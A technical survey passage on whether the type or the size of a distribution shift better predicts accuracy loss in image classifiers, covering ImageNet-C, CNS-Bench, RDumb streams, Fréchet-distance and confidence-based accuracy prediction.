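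CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, is also more sensitive to some frequencies than others. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) used a different norm, limiting the largest change to any single pixel value. Under small limits, low-frequency perturbations barely moved CLIP's internal features, while middle- and high-frequency ones moved them a lot. Training also changes the pattern. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP's first layer suppress high frequencies. The sensitive band can also be in the middle frequencies. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), worst-case perturbations of an ordinary vision transformer on ImageNet were strongest there relative to the two other models the paper examined.

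One recent result points the other way. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) added low-frequency, high-frequency or full-spectrum noise to images for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures. About half of its answers changed in all three cases. However, they filtered the noise and multiplied each kind by the same factor, and they don't state that they equalised the norms afterwards, so the three kinds may have differed in size. Half is also surprisingly high for noise of at most 16 grey levels, since rotating the picture changed only 12% of the model's answers on the same benchmark. The model's answers to the 400 test questions may have been unusually easy to change.

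In a more informative experiment, they placed boxes of the same shape in the same positions on the images and varied the contents. Empty boxes changed 4.3% of answers, random characters 6.4%, and a sentence naming a different answer 19.2%. The pixel norms may not be exactly equal, but they should be similar for random and meaningful text, and the meaningful text changed three times as many answers. For a model that can read text in images, the meaning of that text is part of the perturbation's type, and pixel norms don't measure it.

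The same perturbation of the same image may also be more or less harmful depending on how the question put to such a model is worded. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) splits a perturbation's mean squared pixel change across frequencies. Motion blur acts on high frequencies, JPEG compression on middle ones and a brightness change on the lowest. The paper then compares this split with the frequencies that the model's attention lets through, which depend on the prompt.

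Different kinds of perturbation seem to affect accuracy more similarly when their size is measured inside the model. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), the accuracy of CLIP and of DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, fell roughly linearly as perturbed versions of an image spread further apart in the model's own features, across many kinds of perturbation. This gives some support to magnitude as a predictor of accuracy, but the classifier uses these features to decide, so the measure already includes much of the model's reaction to each perturbation.

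## Does ImageNet-C say how large its shifts are?

ImageNet-C rates the severity of its shifts from 1 to 5, but these ratings are not comparable in size across types. Blur at severity 3 and noise at severity 3 need not be equal in KL divergence, pixel norm or any other measure of size. This matters little for comparing classifiers, the benchmark's main purpose, but it makes ImageNet-C weak evidence on whether some types of shift reduce accuracy more than others of the same size. Later benchmarks have tried to build better scales, mostly by holding something other than a divergence constant.

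### Fifteen corruptions at five levels

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by altering the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. They wrote code for 15 corruptions in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
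- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions at five severity levels each, which gives 75 altered copies of the validation set. The corruptions are applied only at test time, so the network stays fixed. Every copy has the same labels and class proportions, so all 75 shifts are input corruption and their KL_y is zero. ImageNet-C therefore can't be used to compare noise with class imbalance.

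A severity level is a parameter setting in the code. For Gaussian noise, it sets the standard deviation, which rises from 0.08 at level 1 to 0.38 at level 5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. For defocus blur, it mainly sets the radius of the disc used to average pixels, which rises from 3 to 10 pixels. The settings are hand-chosen, and no formula connects the level 3 standard deviation of 0.18 for noise to the level 3 radius of 6 pixels for blur.

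The size of the change also varies within a level, because Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where possible. For example, each fog cloud is unique. They also saved all the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the noisy photographs have a little compression as well as noise.

### Dividing by AlexNet's errors

Some corruptions cause far more errors than others. To make the error rates more comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided them by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

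corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five levels) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five levels)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions.

Under Gaussian noise, for example, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of the images on average over the five severity levels, and a ResNet-50 misclassifies about 70.8%. The ResNet-50's corruption error is therefore 70.8 / 88.6, or 80%. Under JPEG compression, AlexNet misclassifies 60.7% and the ResNet-50 about 46.6%, so the ResNet-50's corruption error is 77%. The two corruption errors are nearly the same, although noise lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 47 points and compression lowered it by 23.

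The next table shows the average accuracy drops for both networks. AlexNet's error on unaltered photographs is 43.5% and the ResNet-50's is 23.9%. The ResNet-50's drops are AlexNet's drops multiplied by the ratios in the paper, so rounding may have moved them by about a quarter of a percentage point.

| Corruption | AlexNet's accuracy drop (points) | ResNet-50's accuracy drop (points) | ResNet-50's corruption error (%) |
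|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 45.1 | 46.9 | 80 |
| Shot noise | 45.9 | 49.1 | 82 |
| Impulse noise | 48.8 | 52.2 | 83 |
| Defocus blur | 38.5 | 37.3 | 75 |
| Frosted glass blur | 39.1 | 49.3 | 89 |
| Motion blur | 35.1 | 37.6 | 78 |
| Zoom blur | 36.3 | 39.9 | 80 |
| Snow | 43.2 | 43.6 | 78 |
| Frost | 39.2 | 38.0 | 75 |
| Fog | 38.4 | 30.3 | 66 |
| Brightness | 13.0 | 8.1 | 57 |
| Contrast | 41.8 | 37.2 | 71 |
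| Elastic distortion | 21.1 | 30.8 | 85 |
| Pixelation | 28.3 | 31.4 | 77 |
| JPEG compression | 17.2 | 22.7 | 77 |

Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for how hard each corruption was for AlexNet, not for how large the corruption is. Fog lowered AlexNet's accuracy almost twice as much as elastic distortion did, but the two lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by about the same amount. SqueezeNet, a small network about as accurate as AlexNet on clean photographs, lost 39 points to JPEG compression, while AlexNet lost 17. All of these networks were trained on the same photographs and tested on the same altered ones, so any measure of the divergence between the two sets of images is the same for every network.

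### What the scores reveal about type

Researchers still use ResNet-50, an old network, to test robustness. *RDumb++* (2026), for example, used it for all its experiments. At the benchmark's levels, noise lowered this network's accuracy the most, by an average of 49 points, compared with 41 for blur and about 30 for the weather and digital groups. The drops also vary widely within groups. In the weather group, they range from 8 points for brightness to 44 for snow.

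The benchmark's brightness settings are mild for this network, but that doesn't make brightness a mild type of shift. Stronger settings would have lowered the network's accuracy more, and at the extreme, every photograph turns white and the classifier can only guess. Redefining all five levels of brightness could move it from the bottom of the table to the top, even though the type of shift would be the same.

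The scores do support some narrower conclusions. Within one corruption, a higher level generally means a stronger alteration, so the benchmark can show how fast accuracy falls as noise or fog increases. It can also show that networks have different weaknesses, as fog and elastic distortion did above. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) compared newer architectures on three of the corruptions and found that the models' ranking changed from one corruption to another. When they varied only the contrast, over seven levels, the ranking also changed with the level.

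### A drop we can see under a shift we can't measure

Khorasani and colleagues complain that distribution shift is "observed but never measured" on standard benchmarks such as ImageNet-C. If a network loses 47 points of accuracy under Gaussian noise, the drop alone doesn't show whether the network is fragile or the noise is so strong that any network would fail.

The complaint is fair, but their own experiment has the same weakness, since the divergence that they report leaves the noise out.

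Friedman and Chowers make a similar complaint about collections of real photographs such as WILDS, in which the training and test data differ by an unknown amount. They count ImageNet-C among the datasets whose shifts an experimenter can control, but object that its corruptions are unrealistic. The two papers don't really contradict each other, because ImageNet-C orders severity within each corruption but gives no way to compare fog with noise.

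The size of ImageNet-C's shifts can be calculated or estimated by some measures. Every altered photograph has a clean original, so anyone can compute the pixel norm of the change. Schneider and colleagues estimated a Wasserstein distance from network features, and other researchers have computed Fréchet distances for CIFAR-10-C, a smaller counterpart to ImageNet-C. Researchers still can't compute KL divergence for real photographs.

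The accuracy drops give a lower bound on the size of each shift, because a fixed classifier cannot lose more accuracy than the total variation (TV) distance between the two test distributions. The ResNet-50's drop of 52 points under impulse noise means that the TV between the clean and noisy images, pooled over the five severity levels, is at least about 0.52. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is then at least 0.54 nats. Testing more networks can raise the lower bound. For JPEG compression, AlexNet's results imply a TV of at least 0.17, and SqueezeNet's raise that to 0.39. The drops give no upper bound, since a large shift may not reduce accuracy.

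### Does a ranking of models need a measure of size?

One reply to the complaint is that ImageNet-C exists to rank models, which only requires testing them on the same images, whatever the size of the shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that any baseline could replace AlexNet, even one that is always wrong, in which case the corruption error is just the raw error rate. Their results for seven networks support this, because ranking by average raw error gives the same order as ranking by mCE. The ResNet-50 is best on both measures, with an mCE of 76.7% and an average error of 61%, and SqueezeNet is worst, with 104.4% and 82%.

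The reply is convincing when one model is better almost everywhere. It is weaker when models have different strengths, because the ranking then depends on which corruptions are in the set and how strong they are. The ranking also depends on how robustness is defined. VGG-11, another older network, has a better mCE than AlexNet, 93.5% against 100%. But Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version, which divides the rise in a model's error from clean to corrupted images by the rise in AlexNet's. VGG-11 scores 123.3% on this measure because it loses more accuracy than AlexNet, even though it makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images. The ResNet-50 is also slightly worse than AlexNet on this measure, at 105.0%.

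Another reply is that no single divergence could make the types of shift comparable anyway. Suppose, for example, that the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and that noise multiplies its standard deviation by ten while blur divides it by ten.

| Measure | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| KL from shifted to clean (nats) | 47.2 | 1.8 |
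| KL from clean to shifted (nats) | 1.8 | 47.2 |
| TV | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wasserstein distance (in clean standard deviations) | 7.2 | 0.7 |

The KL divergence is 26 times as large for noise as for blur in one direction, and the ratio is reversed in the other. The total variation distance is the same for both, and the Wasserstein distance is ten times as large for noise. An experimenter who set noise and blur to the same size would choose very different pairs of images depending on the measure, and could probably make either one appear more harmful.

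This is a good reason not to expect one correct size for each shift, but it does little to justify reporting no sizes at all. If a benchmark gave several distances for each severity level, readers could at least check whether a finding about shift type holds under all of them or only one.

### Choosing corruptions by their distance from each other

Data augmentation adds altered copies of images to the training data. Several augmentation methods improved results on ImageNet-C. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) asked whether those methods had made networks more robust in general or only to alterations like those in the benchmark.

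To measure how alike two alterations are, they passed images through a network before and after each alteration, took the difference in the features of the last hidden layer, and averaged it over the images. This gives one list of numbers per alteration, and the distance between two alterations is the Euclidean distance between their lists. They defined the minimal sample distance as the distance from the average form of a corruption to the nearest of 100,000 random samples from an augmentation method.

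To test the measure, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the minimal sample distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error on that corruption. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it already varies a lot between ordinary photographs.

In another experiment, they trained networks on a mixture of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As the share of noisy training images shrank, the distance between the average features of the training and test distributions (a simple form of MMD) grew steadily, but the error stayed low until almost no noisy images were left. A few similar training examples were apparently enough, so the distance between whole distributions was a poor guide to the error. The distance to the nearest training example was a much better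 one.

Mintun and colleagues then built ImageNet-C-bar from new corruptions that lie far from those of ImageNet-C in this feature space. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did noticeably worse on it, although some still beat ordinary training. So part of the progress on ImageNet-C had come from training on augmentations that resembled the test corruptions.

ImageNet-C-bar deliberately varies the type of corruption, but its selection rule does not control the size. A corruption can be far from everything in ImageNet-C in feature space and still change a photograph only slightly. The same feature space could be used to measure size. A corruption that leaves images unchanged has a feature vector of zeros, so the distance of any other corruption from that vector measures how much it changes images.

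### Holding a reference network's accuracy constant

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) wanted long streams of test images in which the type of corruption changes but the difficulty doesn't. Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions, applies two of ImageNet-C's corruptions to each image, one after the other. They tested a ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs under every pair of corruptions and every combination of severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, using more than 463 million altered images in total.

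These results make it possible to plan a route from one corruption to the next. Each step either weakens the first corruption by 0.25 or strengthens the second by 0.25, whichever keeps the ResNet-50's accuracy closer to a target. The target is 34% for the easy streams, 17% for the medium and 2% for the hard.

This design matches corruption types by how much they harm one network. The type can't affect that network's accuracy, because Press and colleagues chose the severities to make accuracy equal across types. To learn about type from this design, one would have to measure how large a divergence each corruption must produce to lower the network's accuracy to 17%.

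The match carries over only partly to other networks. A vision transformer scores 42.0% on the medium streams, where the ResNet-50 scores 17.3%, so "medium" describes difficulty for the ResNet-50. Press and colleagues report that the transformer's accuracy is also steady along the streams, which suggests that corruptions balanced for one network are roughly balanced for the other, even if their overall difficulty differs.

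Two test streams that are about equally hard for a fixed network can have opposite effects on one that adapts during testing. The older test for adaptive networks joined ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity 5 into one sequence. A ResNet-50 without adaptation scores 18.0% on that sequence and 17.3% on the medium streams. With an adaptation method called ETA, it scores 43.8% on the old sequence but 1.1% on the medium streams. Type alone can't explain this gap, because the new streams are also ten times as long and mix corruptions gradually.

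Press and colleagues got the best results from the simplest method they tested, which resets the network to its original weights every 1,000 steps. This method raised accuracy on the medium streams to 38.9%.

### Holding image quality constant

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) replaces severity levels with an estimate of how much worse an image looks to people. It relies on Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that compares an altered image with its original and estimates how much of the visual information has survived. The size of the change is

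Δ = max(0, 1 − VIF)

An unaltered image has a Δ of 0, and one that has lost all its visual information has a Δ of 1. The scale is continuous, so a tester can compare noise and blur at any value, such as Δ = 0.4, where both are estimated to have degraded the image equally.

Of the repairs described here, this one comes closest to a matched comparison of types, because its measure depends only on the images and not on any classifier. However, it estimates perceived quality rather than how well people can recognise the object. The paper acknowledges that it works only for corruptions that act on pixels. Like a pixel norm, it could not measure class imbalance. VIF can also exceed 1 when an alteration sharpens the contrast, and the formula then sets the change to zero even though the pixels have changed.

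### Graded shifts from an image generator

Dünkel and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to gradually make changes that simple pixel operations can't, such as putting a dog in a snowstorm or turning it into a sculpture. They worked with 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight are changes of style, such as cartoon, painting, tattoo and plush toy, and six are weather or similar conditions, such as snow, fog and sandstorm.

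For each class and each shift they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of adjustments to the generator's weights. The generator then runs with the weights

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

where θ stands for the original weights, θ_LoRA for the adjustments and s for the scale. At s = 0 the generator draws an ordinary picture of the class, and as s rises to 2.5 the snow gets deeper or the picture more cartoonish. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the drawing process, when the generator settles the layout, so that the object keeps roughly the same shape and position. Training all 1,400 adapters took around 2,000 hours of processor time on graphics cards.

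A strong adapter can erase the object, which makes the label wrong, so Dünkel and colleagues filtered the images with CLIP and DINOv2. In a test on hand-labelled images, the filter removed 88% of those that no longer showed the class and 12% of those that did. The final benchmark has 192,168 images, of which 1% are wrong according to a user study.

They tested more than 40 classifiers. The table gives the accuracy of four of them, averaged over the 14 shifts.

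| Classifier | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt (base), a newer convolutional network | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| CLIP (large) | 87% | 87% | 86% | 85% | 82% |
| DINOv2 (large) | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

CLIP starts with the lowest accuracy of the four models but is more accurate than both convolutional networks at the strongest setting. On the painting shift, an ordinary vision transformer does better than the other architectures at low scales and worse at high ones. A benchmark with a single level per shift would not have shown these changes in ranking.

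The shifts also differ in how suddenly they cause failures. Failures build up gradually under snow, while many images fail at once around s = 1.5 under the cartoon style, possibly because the classifiers start to choose ImageNet's "comic book" class. That answer is understandable, although it is wrong by the benchmark's labels.

The scale s adjusts the strength of each shift, but the same value of s may not produce the same amount of change across shifts. It multiplies an adapter trained separately for each class and shift, so s = 2 of snow may not change an image as much as s = 2 of cartoon style, or even add as much snow to a canoe as to a husky. ImageNet-C's severity levels have the same limitation, though s has finer steps and the pictures are more realistic.

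### Natural test sets

With natural test sets, the type of shift is often as uncertain as its size. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They had not added noise or changed the class proportions, and the new photographs look much like the old ones.

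The accuracy drop also gives a lower bound on the size of this shift. An ordinary network in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) scores 74.9% on ImageNet and 63.0% on ImageNetV2. Apart from sampling error, the TV between the two test distributions must therefore be at least 0.12, which implies a KL of only 0.03 nats or more, though both could be far higher.

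In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to synthetic shifts, such as artificial corruptions, often transferred little or not at all to natural shifts. Because models with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to do better on new test sets, the researchers checked whether each model beat the score that its ImageNet accuracy would predict. Few did, and the main exceptions were trained on larger and more varied data.

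The 2021 paper on adversarial augmentations gives a small example of the same pattern. Its method trains a classifier on images that another network has altered to make them hard for that classifier. The paper lists the ordinary network and four versions of the method, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 75%. All five lost about 10 to 12 points on ImageNetV2. The one with the best mCE lost 12.2 points, and the one with the worst lost 10.4. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, all four versions beat the ordinary network by 0.5 to 5.3 points.

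More realistic synthetic shifts may transfer better. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an even mix of their generated images and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy rose from 27.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet-R and fell from 80.2% to 78.1% on ImageNet. However, they had modelled their eight style shifts on ImageNet-R, so this is transfer between similar types of shift, as one would expect from Mintun and colleagues' results.

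Training on very large datasets has made a bigger difference. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.2%. On ImageNetV2, CLIP scored 70.1% and the ResNet-101 scored 64.3%, so CLIP's accuracy fell about half as much.

CLIP may be more robust, but the shift may also have been smaller for it. The size of a shift depends on the training data as well as the test data, and CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, which surely included sketches, cartoons and blurred snapshots. Its makers did not release that collection. Even a perfect measurement of the distance between ImageNet and ImageNet-C would not show how far the test images are from the images CLIP was trained on.

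## Does a measured distance predict the accuracy drop?

A measured distance predicts accuracy fairly well within one family of shifts but poorly outside it. On CIFAR-10-C, a distance between network features accounts for about 87% of the variation in error across 19 kinds of corruption, so the type of corruption can explain little more. On natural photographs, a distance-based rule fitted on artificial corruptions predicts accuracy less well than the classifier's average confidence does. The better predictors depend on how the classifier handles the new images, not just on how far the images have shifted.

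### Shifts drawn from an image generator

A diffusion model generates an image by gradually transforming random noise. Friedman and Chowers ran one in a mode that adds no further randomness, so the same starting noise, or latent code, always gives the same image. The code for a CIFAR-10-like image is a list of 3,072 numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian. They created three shifts by generating training images from one region of codes and test images from another.

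In the extend shift, the training codes come from half of a sphere, and the test region grows past the edge of that half. In the overlap shift, the test codes come from a half-sphere rotated away from the training one. In the truncation shift, the training codes are less spread out than the test codes.

The test images look much like the training images, but every classifier lost accuracy as the shifts grew. Friedman and Chowers also measured each shift by the average distance from a test image to its nearest training image. On the CIFAR-10-like sets, accuracy fell roughly linearly as this distance grew. The decline was less steep for networks trained with random image alterations, though these still lost around ten points. The paper gives no R² for the lines and doesn't name the distance it used between images, so their fit is hard to judge.

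Truncation seemed to reduce accuracy the most, but this is not a matched comparison. The size of the extend and overlap shifts is set by an angle, while the size of truncation is set by the spread of the codes.

The KL divergence of these shifts can be calculated from the codes, because an invertible function leaves it unchanged and Friedman and Chowers assume that their generator is invertible. If the training codes have a standard deviation of 0.9 and the test codes 1, each of the 3,072 numbers in a code contributes 0.012 nats, for a total of 37. TV is almost exactly 1, because nearly all training codes have a length close to 50 and nearly all test codes a length close to 55.

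The half-spheres are just as misleading. In 3,072 dimensions, almost every random code is within a degree or two of a right angle to any fixed direction, so the method in the paper's appendix puts nearly all the training codes in a thin ring 45 degrees from the centre of the half-sphere. Setting the extend shift to 10 degrees moves this ring by about 5 degrees, ten times its typical spread. The distributions then hardly overlap, even though the regions may overlap a great deal. As a result, TV is close to its maximum at all but the smallest settings and can't track the fall in accuracy, whereas nearest-neighbour distance can.

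Nearest-neighbour distance also helps to explain two other results. Doubling the number of training images from the same region did not make a small residual network more robust to the overlap shift. If images vary in about 20 independent ways, doubling their number brings the nearest neighbour only about 3% closer. Training on codes from the whole latent space made the network's accuracy independent of the overlap angle. Those codes are spread evenly in all directions, so every overlap test set is equally far from them, and accuracy should be the same at every angle even if the network is not especially robust.

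### A cliff instead of a slope

Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, found a much more abrupt fall in accuracy. They added ten degrees of Gaussian noise to MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. Each degree adds 0.08 to the noise's standard deviation, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. The networks trained on clean digits and on degree 1, so only degrees 2 to 10 were new.

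The table gives the average accuracy of networks that were trained in the ordinary way and chosen for their accuracy at degree 1. The last column describes a straight line fitted to the eleven values.

| Degree | Noise (standard deviation) | Accuracy (%) | Straight-line fit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.7 | 104.0 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 99.2 | 92.7 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 97.4 | 81.4 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 85.2 | 70.1 |
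| 4 | 0.32 | 55.4 | 58.8 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 27.9 | 47.5 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 15.7 | 36.3 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 12.0 | 25.0 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 10.5 | 13.7 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 10.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 10.3 | −8.9 |

Accuracy barely changes up to degree 2, falls by 57 points between degrees 3 and 5, and levels off near 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten digits. The fitted line overestimates accuracy by 20 points at degrees 5 and 6 and predicts a negative accuracy at degree 10, yet its R² is 0.88. A high R² shows that accuracy falls as the shift grows, but individual predictions can still be poor.

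This doesn't contradict Friedman and Chowers, who may have covered a range where the curve is nearly straight. Accuracy can't keep falling in a straight line once a classifier is down to guessing. For a single type of shift, stretching the scale can turn any steadily falling curve into a straight line, so whether the curve is straight matters less than whether the same curve works for different classifiers and types of shift.

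A measured distance does not predict the accuracy drop across different classifiers. Among ordinarily trained networks chosen for their accuracy at degree 4, a small four-layer network fell from 77.8% at that degree to 26.5% at degree 6, while a ResNet-50 fell from 97.4% to 54.8%. The training method also matters. At degree 2, networks trained on blends of clean and slightly noisy digits scored 98.2%, about the same as the ordinary networks in the table, but at degree 5 they scored 69.1%, 41 points higher than the ordinary networks.

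Li and colleagues suggest that networks fail when noise covers the features they rely on. Maps of the image regions that influenced each decision showed that a network trained in the ordinary way used small local details, which noise easily hides. The network that did best under the heaviest noise relied more on the digit's overall shape.

Pretraining can bring the cliff much closer. Li and colleagues took a ResNet-50 from CLIP, kept its features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, using clean digits. It scored 98.1% on clean digits but 55.4% at degree 1, where a network trained from scratch on the same digits scored over 40 points higher. Rotating the digits by 10 degrees instead lowered the CLIP network's accuracy by only 1.6 points. Li and colleagues think that noise of this kind is rare in CLIP's training data, while rotation is more common. (They did not match the two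 shifts in size.)

Distance from the training data may not even rank shifts correctly by how much they lower accuracy, as a further experiment with rotation shows. Networks trained on clean and very noisy digits also did well on the noise levels in between, but training on upright and strongly rotated digits did not reliably help at the angles in between, and sometimes lowered accuracy on slightly rotated digits. Adding shifted images to the training data can therefore reduce its distance to a test set without making the network more accurate on that set.

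### One distance for nineteen corruptions

Deng and Zheng proposed in 2021 to use the distance between datasets to predict accuracy without test labels. One first computes the Fréchet distance between the training images and each of many labelled shifted sets, then fits a line from distance to accuracy. For a new set without labels, one computes its distance and reads the predicted accuracy off the line. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training features, and μ′ and Σ′ those of the test features, then

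(Fréchet distance)² = |μ − μ′|² + trace(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and measured the distance to corrupted versions of the test set. Two of these had nearly the same Fréchet distance, 223.36 and 224.04, but the network scored 61.06% on one and 46.99% on the other. The gap was even larger for MMD, with accuracies of 66.53% and 47.73% at distances of 87.63 and 88.35. Each test set has 10,000 images, so sampling error can't explain gaps of this size.

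Distance is still quite informative about accuracy in their own results, although they conclude that it is not a reliable stand-in. The pairs do show that equal distances don't imply equal accuracy. The table gives the R² between each method's score and the network's error, averaged over three networks. The CIFAR test sets cover 19 corruptions at five severity levels, and TinyImageNet-C, which has 200 classes, covers 15.

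| Method | What it measures | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | Gap between training and test features | 0.874 | 0.864 | 0.847 |
| ProjNorm | Gap between a network's weights after fine-tuning on training images and on test images | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.972 |
| Average confidence | Probability the network gives to its own answers | 0.916 | 0.936 | 0.727 |
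| Agreement | How often two networks give the same answer | 0.785 | 0.927 | 0.599 |
| Dispersion score | Separation between the predicted classes | 0.972 | 0.962 | 0.970 |

For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C, a linear fit of accuracy on Fréchet distance has an R² of 0.858. If accuracy across the test sets has a standard deviation of 15 points, the fit's predictions are typically off by 5.7 points. The difference in accuracy between two sets at the same distance then has a standard deviation of 8 points. Among 95 test sets, some pair at similar distances will almost certainly differ by 14 points or more.

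Part of the remaining 14% of the variation probably comes from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, as with the noisy digits, rather than from the type of shift. The rank correlation between Fréchet distance and error is 0.964, so ranking the test sets by distance gives nearly the same order as ranking them by error. Xie and colleagues also note that distance-based predictions tend to fail where the error is high.

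This is strong evidence against the general claim that type matters more than magnitude. Khorasani and colleagues found an R² of 0.042 with a measure that could not detect noise. With a measure that detects every corruption, size accounts for 86% of the variation across all 19 types, so type can account for at most the other 14%. But all these shifts are input corruptions, and their sizes vary widely by design. The result doesn't show how class imbalance would compare with noise.

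### Why features do better than pixels

A network's last layer usually computes the class scores as a linear function of its features, so the network is equally accurate on two labelled test sets with the same features, however much their pixels differ. A pixel distance also counts every change that earlier layers discard. For example, brightening a whole photograph may change its pixels as much as adding noise does, but a network can learn to ignore brightness much more easily than noise. Friedman and Chowers write of their own results that a robust classifier's accuracy should not fall steadily as image distance grows, because two images with very different pixels may show nearly the same object.

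A feature distance therefore already takes some account of the type of shift, because it gives less weight to changes that the network has learned to ignore and more to those that it passes on. The distance also depends on the network, and its R² on the same CIFAR-10-C images was 0.950 for a ResNet-18 and 0.814 for a wider version of the ResNet-50. Xie and colleagues did not compare it with a pixel distance, so the case for using features rests more on this reasoning about weighting than on a direct comparison.

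Features can still move without changing the network's predictions. In the earlier example of two classes in a plane, moving every point right lowers accuracy and moving every point up by the same amount has no effect on it, but the Fréchet distance is the same for both shifts.

Xie and colleagues therefore replaced distance with separation. Their dispersion score groups the test images by the label that the network predicts, then measures how far the centres of these groups lie from the centre of all the images:

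dispersion score = ln [ Σ_j m_j · |μ_j − μ|² / (k − 1) ]

Here k is the number of classes, m_j is the number of images that the network assigns to class j, μ_j is the average of those images' features, and μ is the average over all test images. If corruption makes the classes overlap more, the class averages move closer together and the score falls. The score doesn't use training images, so it doesn't measure how far the test images have shifted from the training data. It still predicts error better than the Fréchet distance does, which suggests that the separation between classes matters more than the size of the shift.

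Only the distance between classes seems to matter here. Xie and colleagues also measured how tightly each group clusters around its own centre and found almost no relation to accuracy. They acknowledge that their approach is limited under adversarial perturbations. This is probably because these can push an image deep into the wrong group, so the groups stay well separated even though the predictions are wrong.

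### From artificial corruptions to natural photographs

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, tested whether a rule learned from some shifts works on others. They fitted lines on some of ImageNet-C's corruptions, then predicted the accuracy of 12 ImageNet classifiers on different corruptions and on six natural test sets, including ImageNetV2, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. To make the test fair, they did not split similar shifts between fitting and testing, so a rule fitted on one kind of blur, for instance, was not tested on another.

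Their own method uses the network's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. Networks are often overconfident, so average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy. Guillory and colleagues instead used the difference of confidences:

difference of confidences = average confidence on the original test set − average confidence on the new one

Suppose a network has an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 76% on ImageNet, and its average confidence falls to 65% on a new set. Using average confidence as the estimate of accuracy would give 65%. The difference of confidences is 15 points, so the simplest version of the method subtracts 15 points from 76% and predicts 61%. The main version fits a line relating the difference of confidences to the actual drop in accuracy.

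The table gives each prediction's average error in percentage points. The last column covers ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that its makers selected because ImageNet classifiers misclassify them.

| Prediction | Other corruptions | Natural test sets | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays the same | 33 | 23 | 87 |
| Accuracy equals average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Line fitted to MMD | Below 7.6 | 10 | Above 47.6 |
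| Line fitted to Fréchet distance | 3.9 | Above 9.2 | Above 47.6 |
| Line fitted to difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |

On unfamiliar corruptions, Fréchet distance predicted accuracy as well as any other method, with an error of 3.9 points. On natural photographs, it did worse than average confidence, which needs no fitting. Predictions based on the accuracy of a second classifier, trained to tell the old images from the new, were hardly better than assuming no change. Someone who tested these methods only on artificial corruptions would have concluded that distance and confidence work equally well.

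Confidence also predicts the accuracy drop poorly in some cases. On ImageNet-A, where networks are often confident and wrong, the best prediction was off by 38.9 points. Fitting the line on natural shifts, which are more similar to ImageNet-A, instead of corruptions only reduced the error to 29.3 points. The difference of confidences did worse than average confidence on two of the eight held-out corruptions, both blurs, and gave little or no benefit for networks trained on artificially altered images. Guillory and colleagues suggest that corruptions affect such networks unusually little, so corruptions are a poor guide to how they behave on other shifts.

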